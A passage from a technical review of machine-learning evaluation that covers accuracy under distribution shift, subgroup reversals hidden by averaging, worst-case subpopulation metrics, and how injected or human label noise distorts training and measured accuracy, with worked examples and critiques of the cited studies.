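| Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |
| Ordinary training | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% |

Some decline is inevitable, because noise destroys information and because models picked for their results at level 4 probably did slightly better there by chance. The change in ranking is more informative. CAD and Mixup start with nearly equal accuracy, but two levels later Mixup leads by more than 10 points. Larger networks also declined, and the steepest relative falls in the study came from a ResNet-50 trained with VREx, which lost 50.3% of its level-4 accuracy at level 5 and 73.1% at level 6. Averaging over severities, as ImageNet-C does, hides such differences. Plotting accuracy against severity would show them, much as plotting it against the perturbation budget does for adversarial attacks.

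The type of shift matters in the same way, but many papers test only one. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) surveyed work on uncertainty probes, small classifiers that use a language model's internal activations to predict whether its answer is reliable. Of the papers surveyed, 54% tested robustness under a single type of distribution shift, and no two used the same combination of shifted datasets.

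Their own experiments show how much this can hide. They kept the test questions fixed and trained more than 2,000 probes on data increasingly unlike them. The score is 1 if a probe ranks answers by reliability as well as possible and 0 if it does no better than chance. These are the results for short answers from the language model Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | Trained on matching data | Trained on a range of other datasets | Trained on one other dataset for the same task |
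|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA (a simple probe on a middle layer) | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| HUQ-SATMD (a probe combined with the model's own probabilities) | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.14 |
| The model's own probabilities, without a probe | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

HUQ-SATMD does worse than chance when trained on one other dataset, but a paper that tested only the middle condition would report that it is robust and better than SAPLMA. The model's own probabilities need no training on labelled answers, so their score stays at 0.57, which is higher than that of any probe Stacey and colleagues trained on one other dataset.

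## Averages and subgroups within shifted data

Even a single shifted test set contains different kinds of sample. If group g makes up a share π_g of the set, then a model's accuracy on the whole set is

$$\mathrm{acc}_Q(f) = \sum_g \pi_g\,\mathrm{acc}_g(f)$$

A tester who picks a model by this average assumes that the groups will appear in the same proportions in deployment. In the invented example below, four of ten shifted images contain a misleading cue, such as a cow standing on sand when most training pictures with sand showed camels. Researchers call a link like the one between sand and camels a spurious correlation, which helps on clean data but misleads elsewhere.

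| Model | Clean accuracy | Correct on six ordinary images | Correct on four misleading images | Accuracy on all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 2 | 3 | 50% |
| B | 80% | 4 | 2 | 60% |
| C | 90% | 6 | 1 | 70% |

Models with higher clean accuracy are more accurate across all ten images but less accurate on the four misleading ones. If more than four sevenths of the images the models were used on were misleading, A would be the best choice and C the worst.

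The mix also affects how far accuracy drops. Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 and gave each test image a confusion score, which is high when the networks' averaged prediction is spread over several classes. From the CIFAR-10 test set to CINIC-10, a noisier collection with the same classes, the mean score rose from 0.357 to 0.640 and accuracy fell from 83% to 57%. Most of the drop came from images with high scores, which were more common in the shifted sets.

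### A search for images that reverse the trend

Accuracy-on-the-line, the tendency of models with higher clean accuracy to do better on shifted data too, describes averages over whole test sets. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for subsets where the opposite is true. Their method, OODSelect, starts from a matrix Z with a row for each model and a column for each shifted sample. The entry Z_ij is 1 if model i is right on sample j and 0 if not. A selection vector s marks S of the samples with a 1, so model i's accuracy on the selection is

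$$\mathrm{acc}_i(s) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_j Z_{ij}\,s_j$$

The aim is to find the s that gives the lowest correlation, across models, between this accuracy and clean accuracy after both are probit-transformed (Φ⁻¹). The models and their clean accuracies stay the same throughout. In the example above, selecting the four misleading images turns a perfect positive correlation into a perfect negative one, even without the transformation.

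Real test sets have far too many subsets to check one by one. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore let each s_j take any value between 0 and 1 and use gradient descent to minimize

$$\mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{acc}_P,\ \mathrm{acc}(s)\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

where the second term keeps the selection close to the intended size. The result may not be the best possible subset.

They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and used 60% of them for the search, 20% to choose its settings, and the remaining 20% to calculate the reported correlations. For each dataset, the table shows the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower, the level below which they no longer call it weak. The shares are recalculated from the sample counts.

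| Shifted data | Correlation on the whole set | Size of subset | Share of the set | Correlation on the subset | Rank correlation on the subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital | 0.85 | 55,000 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments (toxic or not) | 0.98 | 25,000 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue samples, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 | 41% | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| Photographs from LabelMe | 0.95 | 800 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
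| Tissue samples, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife camera at a new location | 0.89 | 1,500 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS (sketches of objects) | 0.81 | 250 | 6% | −0.30 | +0.35 |

The paper's figures are not quite consistent. It gives the chest X-ray subset as 75% of the data in one place and 77% in another. The correlation for that subset is −0.60 in a figure but −0.46 in the detailed results. For PACS, the text describes a reversing subset of 8% and has the correlation reaching 0.01 at 60% of the images, but in the detailed results it reaches 0.01 at 750 images, or 19%. The text also reports a notable negative correlation for a 30% subset of the wildlife images, but the detailed results for subsets near that size show correlations between −0.26 and −0.12, which the paper elsewhere classes as weak. These discrepancies don't affect the main finding, though only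 the chest X-rays support the abstract's statement that some subsets cover more than half of a test set.

The rank correlations in the last column of the table matter more because they depend only on the order of the models, so a few extreme models can't dominate them. Salaudeen and colleagues write that using rank correlation leaves their conclusions unchanged. That is fair for the X-rays, the comments, the LabelMe photographs and the wildlife camera, but for PACS and hospital 5 the rank correlation on these subsets is positive. The PACS reversal at 250 images is therefore doubtful.

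On the selected 55,000 X-ray images, better clean accuracy goes with slightly worse results, so the strong upward trend on the whole set must come from the other 23%. In PACS, by contrast, the search had to discard 94% of the images before the correlation reached −0.3. A larger selected subset thus indicates that fewer of the images share the overall trend.

MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, a news article from the researchers' university, describes the X-ray finding more dramatically, reporting that some of the best models at the first hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at the second. Individual models may well fit that description, but with a correlation of −0.46, clean accuracy accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between models. The description suits a smaller selection of 30,000 images (42%) much better,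 since the correlation there was −0.99. Even that correlation doesn't show how much the models differ in accuracy, because it would be the same whether they ranged from 90% down to 60% or from 71% down to 70%.

### What a successful search proves

A search through tens of thousands of images could find odd subsets in almost any data. Suppose the models differ only in general skill, but luck also affects their answers. Some images will then favour the weaker models by chance, and a search will collect them. The reversal would disappear if new models were tested on the same images, because the luck would be different.

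The held-out models are a good answer to this worry, because chance can't explain a correlation of −0.99 among models that the search never used. But they had the same training data as the other models, and often similar architectures, so they may have learned the same shortcuts. When Salaudeen and colleagues ran the search on some architecture families and tested the result on others, the X-ray reversal was weaker but persisted.

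However, they used the same X-rays for the search and the final test, so the experiment shows that weaker models do better on these particular images but does not provide a rule for recognizing similar ones. A hospital would need such a rule to tell whether its own patients resemble the selection. One could look for a rule in half of the images, using recorded features such as diagnosis and age, and then check whether the reversal also occurs among images with those features in the other half.

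Salaudeen and colleagues reply that the selections are coherent, because subsets of different sizes overlap more than chance would produce, although the search did not require this. But the subsets would be expected to overlap whatever made an image favour weaker models. A wrong reference label could be the reason, since better models match wrong labels less often. The evidence about content is more useful. In the wildlife camera data, the selected pictures include half-hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the rejected ones resemble the training data, with centred animals in daylight. Among the X-rays, a category of pleural conditions (those affecting the lining of the lungs) was present in 68% of the selection and 61% overall, and the selection also differed significantly in sex, race and the presence of support devices. A difference of seven points leaves most of the selection unexplained.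 For datasets without such records, the researchers had AI models describe what set the selected images apart, an approach they call inconsistent. One description for PACS, whose shifted images are all sketches, was "extreme weather conditions".

They also ran two controls. The first used random subsets, where the trend stayed positive (0.84 for 55,000 random X-rays), so taking a subset does not by itself produce a reversal. The second used the images that models most often got wrong, to test whether difficulty alone could explain the reversals. Salaudeen and colleagues report that correlations on these images were near zero and rarely negative, but the correlation was −0.44 on the hardest 7,500 X-rays and −0.51 on the hardest 500 tissue samples from hospital 5. The search found a far stronger reversal (−0.98) in a subset of 7,500 X-rays, so difficulty is at most part of the explanation there.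 Many of the smallest hard sets had correlations of exactly zero, presumably because hardly any model got any of those images right, so they are weak evidence either way.

The result is also unlikely to come from the search having picked mostly one class, which could favour models that tend to give that answer. The share of X-rays labelled "no finding" was 39% in the selection and 38% overall.

The reversal also depends on how the models were trained. Vision-language models that were not trained specifically for these tasks showed positive correlations of 0.62 to 1.00 on the selected images from the five image benchmarks. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against interpreting this as robustness, since these models may have seen all of the images before or none of them. But the result does show that the published subsets don't mislead every kind of model.

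In their preprint, Salaudeen and colleagues write that the positive trend "is often" an artifact of aggregation. They changed this to "can be" in the published abstract, and the weaker claim fits the evidence better.

### Inverse and curved trends in earlier work

Teney, Oh and colleagues had found reversals using the whole shifted test set, without selecting images, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022). They took ten networks already trained on tissue samples from several hospitals and retrained only the last layer of each, with ten random seeds and for one to ten passes through the data. Among the classifiers made from a single network, those with higher clean accuracy usually did worse at the new hospital.

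The differences in clean accuracy were small, and the pattern became obvious only when Teney and colleagues added classifiers trained to rely on different features. It disappeared when they pooled the ten networks and kept only classifiers with ten passes of training, because differences between the networks hid the trend within each. Teney and colleagues argue that earlier surveys missed inverse relations in the same way, because they covered many architectures but too narrow a range of behaviour. In four of five further datasets, they found inverse relations to some extent without the special training method.

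The deliberately varied classifiers show that a trade-off exists, but not how often developers will run into it. The results from ordinary training are more directly useful because they suggest that stopping training when clean accuracy is highest can produce a worse model for the new hospital than stopping at another point.

Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, explain how such relations arise from groups. They trained 500 models on each of six datasets in which one group typically made up 90% of the training data and another 10%, and tested them on an even mix:

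$$\mathrm{acc}_P = 0.9\,a_{\text{maj}} + 0.1\,a_{\text{min}}, \qquad \mathrm{acc}_Q = 0.5\,a_{\text{maj}} + 0.5\,a_{\text{min}}$$

Suppose a change to a model raises its accuracy on the majority group from 90% to 95% and lowers it on the minority group from 60% to 50%. Accuracy on the clean data, which is 90% majority, rises from 87% to 90.5%, while accuracy on an even mix of the two groups falls from 75% to 72.5%. Clean accuracy rises and even-mix accuracy falls whenever the drop in minority accuracy is between one and nine times the gain in majority accuracy.

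Liang and colleagues plotted minority accuracy against majority accuracy and found that the models lay along a curve, which they call a "moon shape". On datasets with spurious correlations, part of the curve sloped downwards, where models that did better on the majority did consistently worse on the minority. On datasets where the minority was merely rare, the relation was nearly linear after the probit transformation. To check the cause, they built training sets of 10,000 images with fixed numbers in each class and each group, and varied only how strongly the class correlated with a misleading feature. The relation became more curved as this correlation grew stronger.

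The same distinction affects forecasts of accuracy on unlabelled data. According to Liang and colleagues, forecasts based on how often models agree are too optimistic under spurious correlations, because models that share a shortcut also share its errors. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of such forecasting methods, found that they fail on groups defined by class and attribute when the two have a strong spurious correlation. The forecasts worked reasonably well on PACS divided by class alone, with an average rank correlation between 0.64 and 0.79 for each of the seven classes. Grouping alone therefore does not make the forecasts fail.

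### The worst-case subpopulation

A tester who doesn't know which groups matter can ask how badly a model does on the worst group of a given size. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, count a distribution Q as a subpopulation if it makes up at least a share α of the data:

$$P = aQ + (1-a)Q' \quad \text{for some } a \ge \alpha$$

where Q′ is the rest. The worst-case risk, W_α, is the highest risk over all such Q. The definition amounts to a limit on importance weights, since no sample may become more than 1/α times as common as it is under P.

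For error rates, a simple count gives a bound. Suppose a model makes 40 errors on 1,000 test images, an overall error rate of 4%. A group of 100 images can contain at most those 40 errors, so its error rate is at most 40%. In general,

$$W_\alpha \le \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{R_P(f)}{\alpha}\right)$$

A model with 96% accuracy may therefore be wrong 40% of the time on a tenth of the data. In the five-point example, the model's error rate on P was 2%, so the bound for α = 0.1 is 20%. The shift in that example made the point 0.1 ten times as common, which raised the error rate to this bound.

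If any collection of samples counts as a group, a tester can always put all the errors into one, and the bound becomes an equality. Every model with a 4% error rate then scores 40%, and the worst case adds nothing to clean accuracy. To learn more, the tester has to define groups by attributes, Z, such as age or region, so that people with the same attributes stay together whether or not the model is right about them. Let μ(Z) be the expected loss for people with attributes Z. Then

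$$W_\alpha = \inf_{\eta}\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\mu(Z)-\eta)_+\big]\Big\}$$

where (·)₊ replaces negative values with zero. This is the average of μ(Z) over the worst share α of the data, which finance calls conditional value-at-risk. Suppose a model errs on 13% of patients over 80, who are a tenth of the total, and on 3% of everyone else. The overall error rate is again 4%, but the worst tenth by age has an error rate of 13%, far below the bound of 40%.

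Because μ(Z) cannot be observed directly, Li, Namkoong and Xia estimate it by training a second model, on part of the test data, to predict the first model's loss from Z. They then average the highest predictions on the rest of the data and correct for the second model's errors. Unlike a list of separate attributes, Z can cover combinations. In models that predict doses of the blood thinner warfarin, for example, errors varied far more across combinations of age and race than across either alone. With all recorded features in Z, the loss on the worst 5% of patients was up to six times the average.

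They also used satellite images to test whether the worst case on old data is useful for choosing a model for new data. The four models had similar accuracy on images from before 2014.

| Model | Average loss, earlier images | Accuracy, earlier images | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Accuracy, 2016–2018, Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, adapted to the task | 2.78 | 61% | 56% | 38% |
| DenseNet, ordinary training | 2.78 | 61% | 53% | 33% |
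| DenseNet, trained for stability across domains | 2.44 | 59% | 51% | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 61% | 53% | 31% |

The third model had the lowest average loss on the earlier images but was the least accurate on later ones. CLIP, which had the lowest worst-case loss on the earlier images, was the most accurate later, both overall and in Africa. This is encouraging, but four models and one dataset are too few to establish a general result. CLIP was also trained on much more varied data than the other models.

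### Named groups, searches and reweighting

The oldest approach is to name groups in advance and report accuracy for each. The results are easy to interpret, but only for groups with enough data. If a model errs on 5 of 50 patients, the 95% interval for its error rate runs from about 4% to 21%. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a large study of clinical models, reports this kind of imprecision. It also points out that the best achievable performance can differ between groups. A higher error rate in one group may therefore mean that its cases are harder to predict and that no change to the model would close the gap.

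Stability evaluation needs no list of groups and reverses the usual question. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, fix a level of risk, r, and look for the smallest change to the data that raises the model's risk to r. The change may move samples, reweight them, or do both, at costs that the tester sets. If moving samples is infinitely expensive, only reweighting remains. One measure of its size is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(q/p) under Q. For an error rate e, the smallest divergence that raises it to r is

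$$r\ln\frac{r}{e} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-e}$$

Raising an error rate from 4% to 40% requires a divergence of 0.64, with each misclassified sample weighted by 10 and every other sample by 0.625. A tester could instead fix the divergence at 0.64 and report 40% as the worst error rate within that distance of P.

The formula contains only e and r, so with 0-1 loss and free reweighting, stability ranks models exactly as clean accuracy does. When comparing models, Blanchet and colleagues avoid this by using cross-entropy, a loss that also depends on how confident the model was. In a small artificial example, their method with reweighting alone put most of the weight on a few points near the model's decision boundary. On real data, their estimates became less precise as the settings approached reweighting alone. Allowing samples to move as well gave a less extreme distribution.

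The penalties chosen for moving and reweighting samples affect which model looks stable. On census income data, adversarial training gave the more stable model when moving samples carried a low penalty, while a method that emphasizes high-loss samples gave the more stable model when reweighting did. The same happened with data on health insurance and COVID-19 deaths.

| Approach | What the tester fixes | What has to be true for the result to apply in deployment |
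|---|---|---|
| Named groups | A list of groups | The groups that matter are on the list and have enough data |
| Search (OODSelect) | A population of models and a subset size | The selected samples share a feature that may be more common in deployment |
| Worst-case subpopulation | Attributes Z and a minimum share α | Z captures the differences that matter, and no kind of sample becomes more than 1/α times as common |
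| Stability evaluation by reweighting | A risk level or a distance from P | Deployment brings familiar samples in new proportions, and the chosen distance reflects how likely a change is |

A practical advantage of named groups over the other approaches is that a new hospital can use them to estimate a model's average error before it has any labels. The hospital counts its patients in each age group, such as those over 80, and reweights the old hospital's error rates to match. This works if the model does as well within each age group at the new hospital as it did at the old one.

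## Injected label noise and the labels that are scored

Reweighting an old hospital's error rates does not help if the labels used to calculate them are wrong. To study this problem, researchers often take correctly labelled data and change some of the labels, so they know which ones are wrong. The conclusions they can draw depend on how they choose the changes and whether they use the noisy labels to train a model or to score it.

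### Symmetric, class-dependent and instance-dependent noise

Symmetric noise changes every label with the same probability, e, the noise rate. The new label is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong classes, so each has probability e/(K − 1). Class-dependent noise has different probabilities for different pairs of classes. The table gives the probability of each recorded label for three equally common classes, with a noise rate of 20% for both types of noise.

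| Correct label | Symmetric: "cat" | "dog" | "truck" | Class-dependent: "cat" | "dog" | "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Dog | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Truck | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A single table of mislabeling probabilities cannot describe instance-dependent noise, because the probabilities also depend on the input. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which is easier to mislabel than a clear one. Theorists also distinguish Massart noise, whose rate varies from input to input, and Tsybakov noise, whose rate may approach one half near the boundary between two classes as long as few inputs are that noisy (*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, 2026).

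*Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd, 2026) examines a real case, 870,514 Google Play apps labeled "removed" or "stable". "Removed" means only that an app disappeared between two observations, but researchers use the labels to predict which apps Google will take down for breaking its rules. For that purpose, the chance of a wrong label depends on the app, because "removed" is wrong for a harmless game that its developer withdrew and "stable" is wrong for a spam app that Google has not caught yet.

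Papers also differ on what a noise rate of 20% means. Some redraw 20% of the labels from all classes, including the correct one. With ten classes, a tenth of the redrawn labels stay correct, so only 18% of all labels are wrong.

### Training on noisy labels or scoring with them

Researchers use "robustness to label noise" to describe two quite different experiments. In a training-noise experiment, they corrupt the training labels and test the resulting model on correct ones. The training data come from the noisy distribution, Q, and the test data come from P. They compare this model with one trained on clean labels and also tested on P, so a claim of robustness is about the training method. Su (2024), in *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification*, reviews work on training with noisy labels and finds that all of it used correct labels for testing.

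In a scoring-noise experiment, the model stays the same and the test data come from Q. A perfect model then scores 1 − e, because it disagrees with every false label. Since even a perfect model scores lower, it makes little sense to call a model fragile because of the drop. The measurement can still be robust if the better model still scores higher on noisy labels. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) uses "robustness" in this sense.

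| | Training noise | Scoring noise |
|---|---|---|
| Labels the experimenter changes | Training labels | Test labels |
| Test distribution | P | Q |
| What "robust" describes | A training method | A way of measuring accuracy |
| Samples that carry the evidence | Clean test points and corrupted training points | Test points whose labels are probably right |

In a training-noise experiment, accuracy on a clean test set shows how much the noise lowered performance, and the model's predictions on the corrupted training points help to explain the drop. For each of these points, the model may predict the correct label despite having been trained on a false one, it may predict the false label, which it has probably memorised, or it may predict some other label.

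The two designs can require different standards of labelling. In *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, Cormack and Kołcz (2009) consider naturally occurring labels, including their mistakes, appropriate for training the spam filters being evaluated. But they call the same labels problematic for scoring, because labels from user feedback contain more errors than the best filters make.

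Natural label noise often affects both the training and the test labels. When Dobles Montalvan and colleagues removed apps with suspicious labels from the training data, the model's test score did not improve. But the test labels, like the training labels, record only whether an app disappeared. A model that had become better at spotting rule-breaking would lose points for every uncaught spam app it flagged, so the result can't show whether the cleaning helped the model spot rule-breaking.

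### Measured accuracy under symmetric noise

Suppose a model with true accuracy a takes a test with symmetric noise, and its errors are independent of the flips. As in the five-point example, it scores a point when it is right and the label has survived, or when it is wrong and the label has flipped to match. With K classes, a flip matches a given wrong answer one time in K − 1, so the measured accuracy is

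$$m = (1-e)\,a + \frac{e\,(1-a)}{K-1}$$

With ten classes and a noise rate of 20%, a model with 95% true accuracy measures 76.1% and one with 90% measures 72.2%. The order is right, but the gap has shrunk from 5 points to 3.9. The same happens to every gap, because the formula is a straight line in a with slope

$$1 - \frac{eK}{K-1}$$

which is 7/9 here. The slope stays positive, and the ranking correct, as long as e is below (K − 1)/K. That limit is 90% for ten classes and 50% for two. A tester who knows e can also solve the formula for a and recover the true accuracy.

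Label noise makes the estimate less precise. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, ask how many noisy test samples are worth one perfectly labelled sample, and find that the number can be surprisingly low. By the formula above, a tester needs about six times as many samples at a noise rate of 20%, and about twice as many at 5%, to estimate the 95% model's accuracy as precisely as with clean labels.

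Lam and Stork's calculation likewise assumes that the labeller's errors are independent of the classifier's, and they derive bounds for cases where this is not true. Counting gives simple bounds. If a model disagrees with 23.9% of the labels and 20% of the labels are wrong, its true error rate is between 3.9% (if it is right wherever the label is wrong) and 43.9% (if it repeats all the labeller's mistakes). A measured accuracy of 76.1% is therefore compatible with any true accuracy from 56.1% to 96.1%.

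### How class-dependent noise can reverse a ranking

Take two equally common classes and two models. Noise now flips 40% of the labels in class 2 and none in class 1.

| | Accuracy on class 1 | Accuracy on class 2 | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 80% | 90% | 78.0% |
| B | 84% | 98% | 91% | 71.8% |

For A, the calculation is

$$0.5 \times 1.00 + 0.5 \times (0.80 \times 0.6 + 0.20 \times 0.4) = 0.78$$

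B is the better model, but A scores more than six points higher. The flips are still random within each class and independent of the models' errors, so the reversal must have another cause.

Label noise can make some errors lower the expected score more than others. Let T_ij be the probability that a point of class i carries the label j. For a point of class i, the correct answer matches the label with probability T_ii and the wrong answer j matches it with probability T_ij, so giving the wrong answer lowers the expected score by T_ii − T_ij. Under symmetric noise, this loss is the same for every error. In the example, it is 1 for an error on class 1 and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for an error on class 2. The noisy test therefore counts errors on class 1, where B makes most of its errors, five times as heavily as errors on class 2.

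Chen and colleagues prove that accuracy is robust if every class keeps its correct label more often than it receives any particular wrong one. The example meets this condition, since class 2 keeps 60% of its labels. There is no contradiction, because the theorem says only that a perfect classifier, if one exists, gets the highest measured accuracy, and that a model close to this maximum is close to perfect. It does not promise the right order for the other models. The paper also bounds how far a model can be from perfect:

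$$1 - a \;\le\; \frac{(1-e) - m}{\min_{i \ne j}\,(T_{ii} - T_{ij})}$$

Here e is the overall noise rate, 20%. For A, the bound on true error is 0.02/0.2, or 10%, so its true accuracy is at least 90%, which is also its actual value. For B, the bound is 0.082/0.2, or 41%, so its true accuracy is only guaranteed to be at least 59%. A tester who relied on these guarantees would again prefer A.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a small noisy validation set is reliable for choosing between models. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, note that such a set is usually the only one available for tuning, so the conclusion would be useful if it held generally. It is reasonable when the differences between models are large, but when they are small, the noise has to be close to symmetric or the tester has to correct for it. With 1,000 validation samples,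 Chen and colleagues' bound also allows an error of up to 4.8 points from sampling alone.

The correction is simple when the flip probabilities are known. In a test of 1,000 points, 700 are labelled "class 1", but 200 of these are really class 2. The other 300 are labelled "class 2", all correctly. A is right on 80% of the 300, which gives its accuracy on class 2, so it should answer "class 1" on about 40 of the 200 flipped points. It agrees with the label on 540 of the 700, so the other 500 agreements must be on the 500 points that really belong to class 1, where its accuracy is 100%.

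Instance-dependent noise is harder to correct for. Suppose that, in a test with two classes, a fifth of the images are so ambiguous that half of their labels are wrong, and all the other labels are correct. On the ambiguous images, any model whose errors are unrelated to the labeller's agrees with the label half the time, however accurate it is. A perfect model therefore has a measured accuracy of 90%. A model that is right on only half of the ambiguous images and all of the others has a true accuracy of 90%, and its measured accuracy is also 90%. The measured accuracies do not distinguish the two models because the models differ only on the ambiguous images.

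### What a network learns from wrong training labels

Label noise can average out in training. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with eight possible inputs and labels that flip a quarter of the time. With eight training samples, one per input, a classifier that fits every label is right on only 75% of clean data. With 32 samples, most of the labels for each input are correct in their example. A classifier can then match at most 75% of the training labels, and the one that does so is right on all clean data.

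A large network trained on images can do both at different times. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, trained a network with two hidden layers on the MNIST digits. They injected symmetric noise into the 60,000 training labels at rates from 0% to 100%, trained for 200 epochs (passes through the data), and tested on 10,000 images with correct labels. The main study had 89 runs. The table gives averages over ten runs at each rate.

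| Noise rate | Best clean test accuracy | Epoch of best accuracy | Epoch when the network has memorised 10% of false labels | Final clean test accuracy | False labels memorised at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% | 109 | – | 98.5% | – |
| 20% | 97.3% | 5.6 | 11.0 | 85.5% | 97.9% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 4.9 | 12.0 | 65.9% | 98.0% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 4.1 | 11.8 | 43.0% | 97.4% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 3.1 | 10.3 | 20.0% | 96.2% |

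With noisy labels, clean test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, before memorisation began around epochs 10 to 12. At epoch 5 with 40% noise, the network still correctly classified 95.7% of the falsely labelled training images. By the end of training, it repeated nearly all of the false labels, and its clean accuracy had fallen close to one minus the noise rate. Chen and colleagues predict this accuracy for a network that fits all its training labels, because such a network makes errors on new data at about the noise rate.

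Whether this training method is robust to 40% noise depends on when training stops. The noise lowers accuracy by 2.1 points at the best epoch and by 32.6 at the last. Baygorrea and Gomes found the best epoch by using correct test labels, which people with noisy data may not have. But the difference is so large that noisy validation labels would be enough. By the formula for symmetric noise, accuracies of 96.5% and 65.9% would appear as about 58% and 41% on the noisy labels.

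A network can match a false label without having memorised it. Baygorrea and Gomes also tried "pair-flip" noise, which relabels each selected digit as the next one up. At a rate of 40%, the network matched 21.0% of the false labels after one epoch. However, it was mistaking digits for the next one up whether or not their labels were false, and this alone would produce matches on 19.4% of the false labels. Only the excess over 19.4% is a sign of memorisation.

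The noise rule matters most at a rate of 100%. When every label was a random wrong class, final test accuracy was 0.5%, far below the 10% that guessing would give. Such labels still carry information, since each one rules out a class, and the network learned to avoid the correct answer. When Baygorrea and Gomes drew the labels at random from all ten classes, accuracy was 10.1%. An experimenter who wants uninformative labels therefore has to draw them from all the classes, including the correct one.

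### An arithmetic task in which false labels came first

In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) report the opposite order of learning. They trained networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The training set was half of the 12,769 possible pairs, with symmetric noise in the labels, and the networks were tested on pairs with correct answers. At the start of training, the networks fitted the false labels faster than the correct ones, and the difference was larger at lower noise rates.

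Liu and Lu explain this by the way they trained. In full-batch training, every update uses the gradient of the loss on the whole training set. Let ∇L_c and ∇L_n be the gradients of the total loss on the n_c correct and the n_n false labels. For a small step, the loss per false label falls at a rate proportional to

$$s_n = \frac{\langle \nabla L_n,\; \nabla L_c + \nabla L_n\rangle}{n_n}$$

and the rate for correct labels has the same form. Because there are few false labels at low noise rates, the progress on them is divided among fewer examples, so each can improve faster. Small batches weaken the effect, because each batch contains different false labels. Baygorrea and Gomes used batches of 256, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

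The task probably contributes too. Images of the same digit look alike, while pairs of numbers with the same remainder have nothing obvious in common. Liu and Lu's networks fitted the whole training set quickly but became accurate on new pairs only much later, so early in training they were apparently memorising even the correct labels one by one.

Liu and Lu trained a network on MNIST to show that the effect is not specific to arithmetic, but the results are no evidence that the network learned false labels first. After one epoch with 5% noise, it matched 10.87% of the false labels and 2.86% of the correct ones. After the next epoch, the figures were 6.47% and 46.29%. A network that is right on 2.86% of images and has memorised nothing would match (1 − 0.0286)/9, or 10.8%, of the false labels by chance. The result with 20% noise also fits this calculation. In the arithmetic task, chance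 matches are below 1%, so correcting for them makes little difference.

More importantly for interpreting memorisation, the networks had learned the rule for addition even with 80% false labels, although their answers did not show it. A known solution for clean data represents numbers as waves of particular frequencies. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron, test accuracy became nearly perfect. In a transformer, a similar filter raised test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8% and reduced the share of false labels the model reproduced from 100% to 36.8%. A model that repeats every false label may therefore still contain the correct rule. Extracting it this way requires knowing the rule's form, and a more general method that selected whole neurons helped much less.

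### Whether random flips resemble human mistakes

Human labeling errors are spread less evenly across classes than symmetric noise. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses CIFAR-100N, a set of human labels for CIFAR-100 in which 40.2% of the labels are wrong. The 100 classes form 20 groups of five similar classes. In 35% of the wrong labels, the annotator chose a class from the correct group, compared with the 4% expected from random flips.

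This difference affects methods for finding false labels. Li and colleagues fine-tuned image models until the models fitted 99–100% of the false labels, then examined the pattern of parameter changes that each training example would produce. Their audit flags an example if its pattern would fit another class better after relabelling. The table shows the results for one model on CIFAR-10.

| Source of the false labels | True share of false labels | Share the audit flagged | Flagged share as a percentage of the true share |
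|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 20.3% | 19.4% | 96% |
| Random flips | 58.4% | 54.8% | 94% |
| One human annotator per image | 16.5% | 11.8% | 72% |
| The noisiest set of human labels | 39.4% | 28.9% | 73% |

The audit measures the noise rate almost exactly when labels are flipped at random, but it misses more than a quarter of the noise in human labels, so testing it only on random flips would overstate its accuracy. On CIFAR-100N, it found 54% of the false labels from outside the correct group but only 28% of those from within it.

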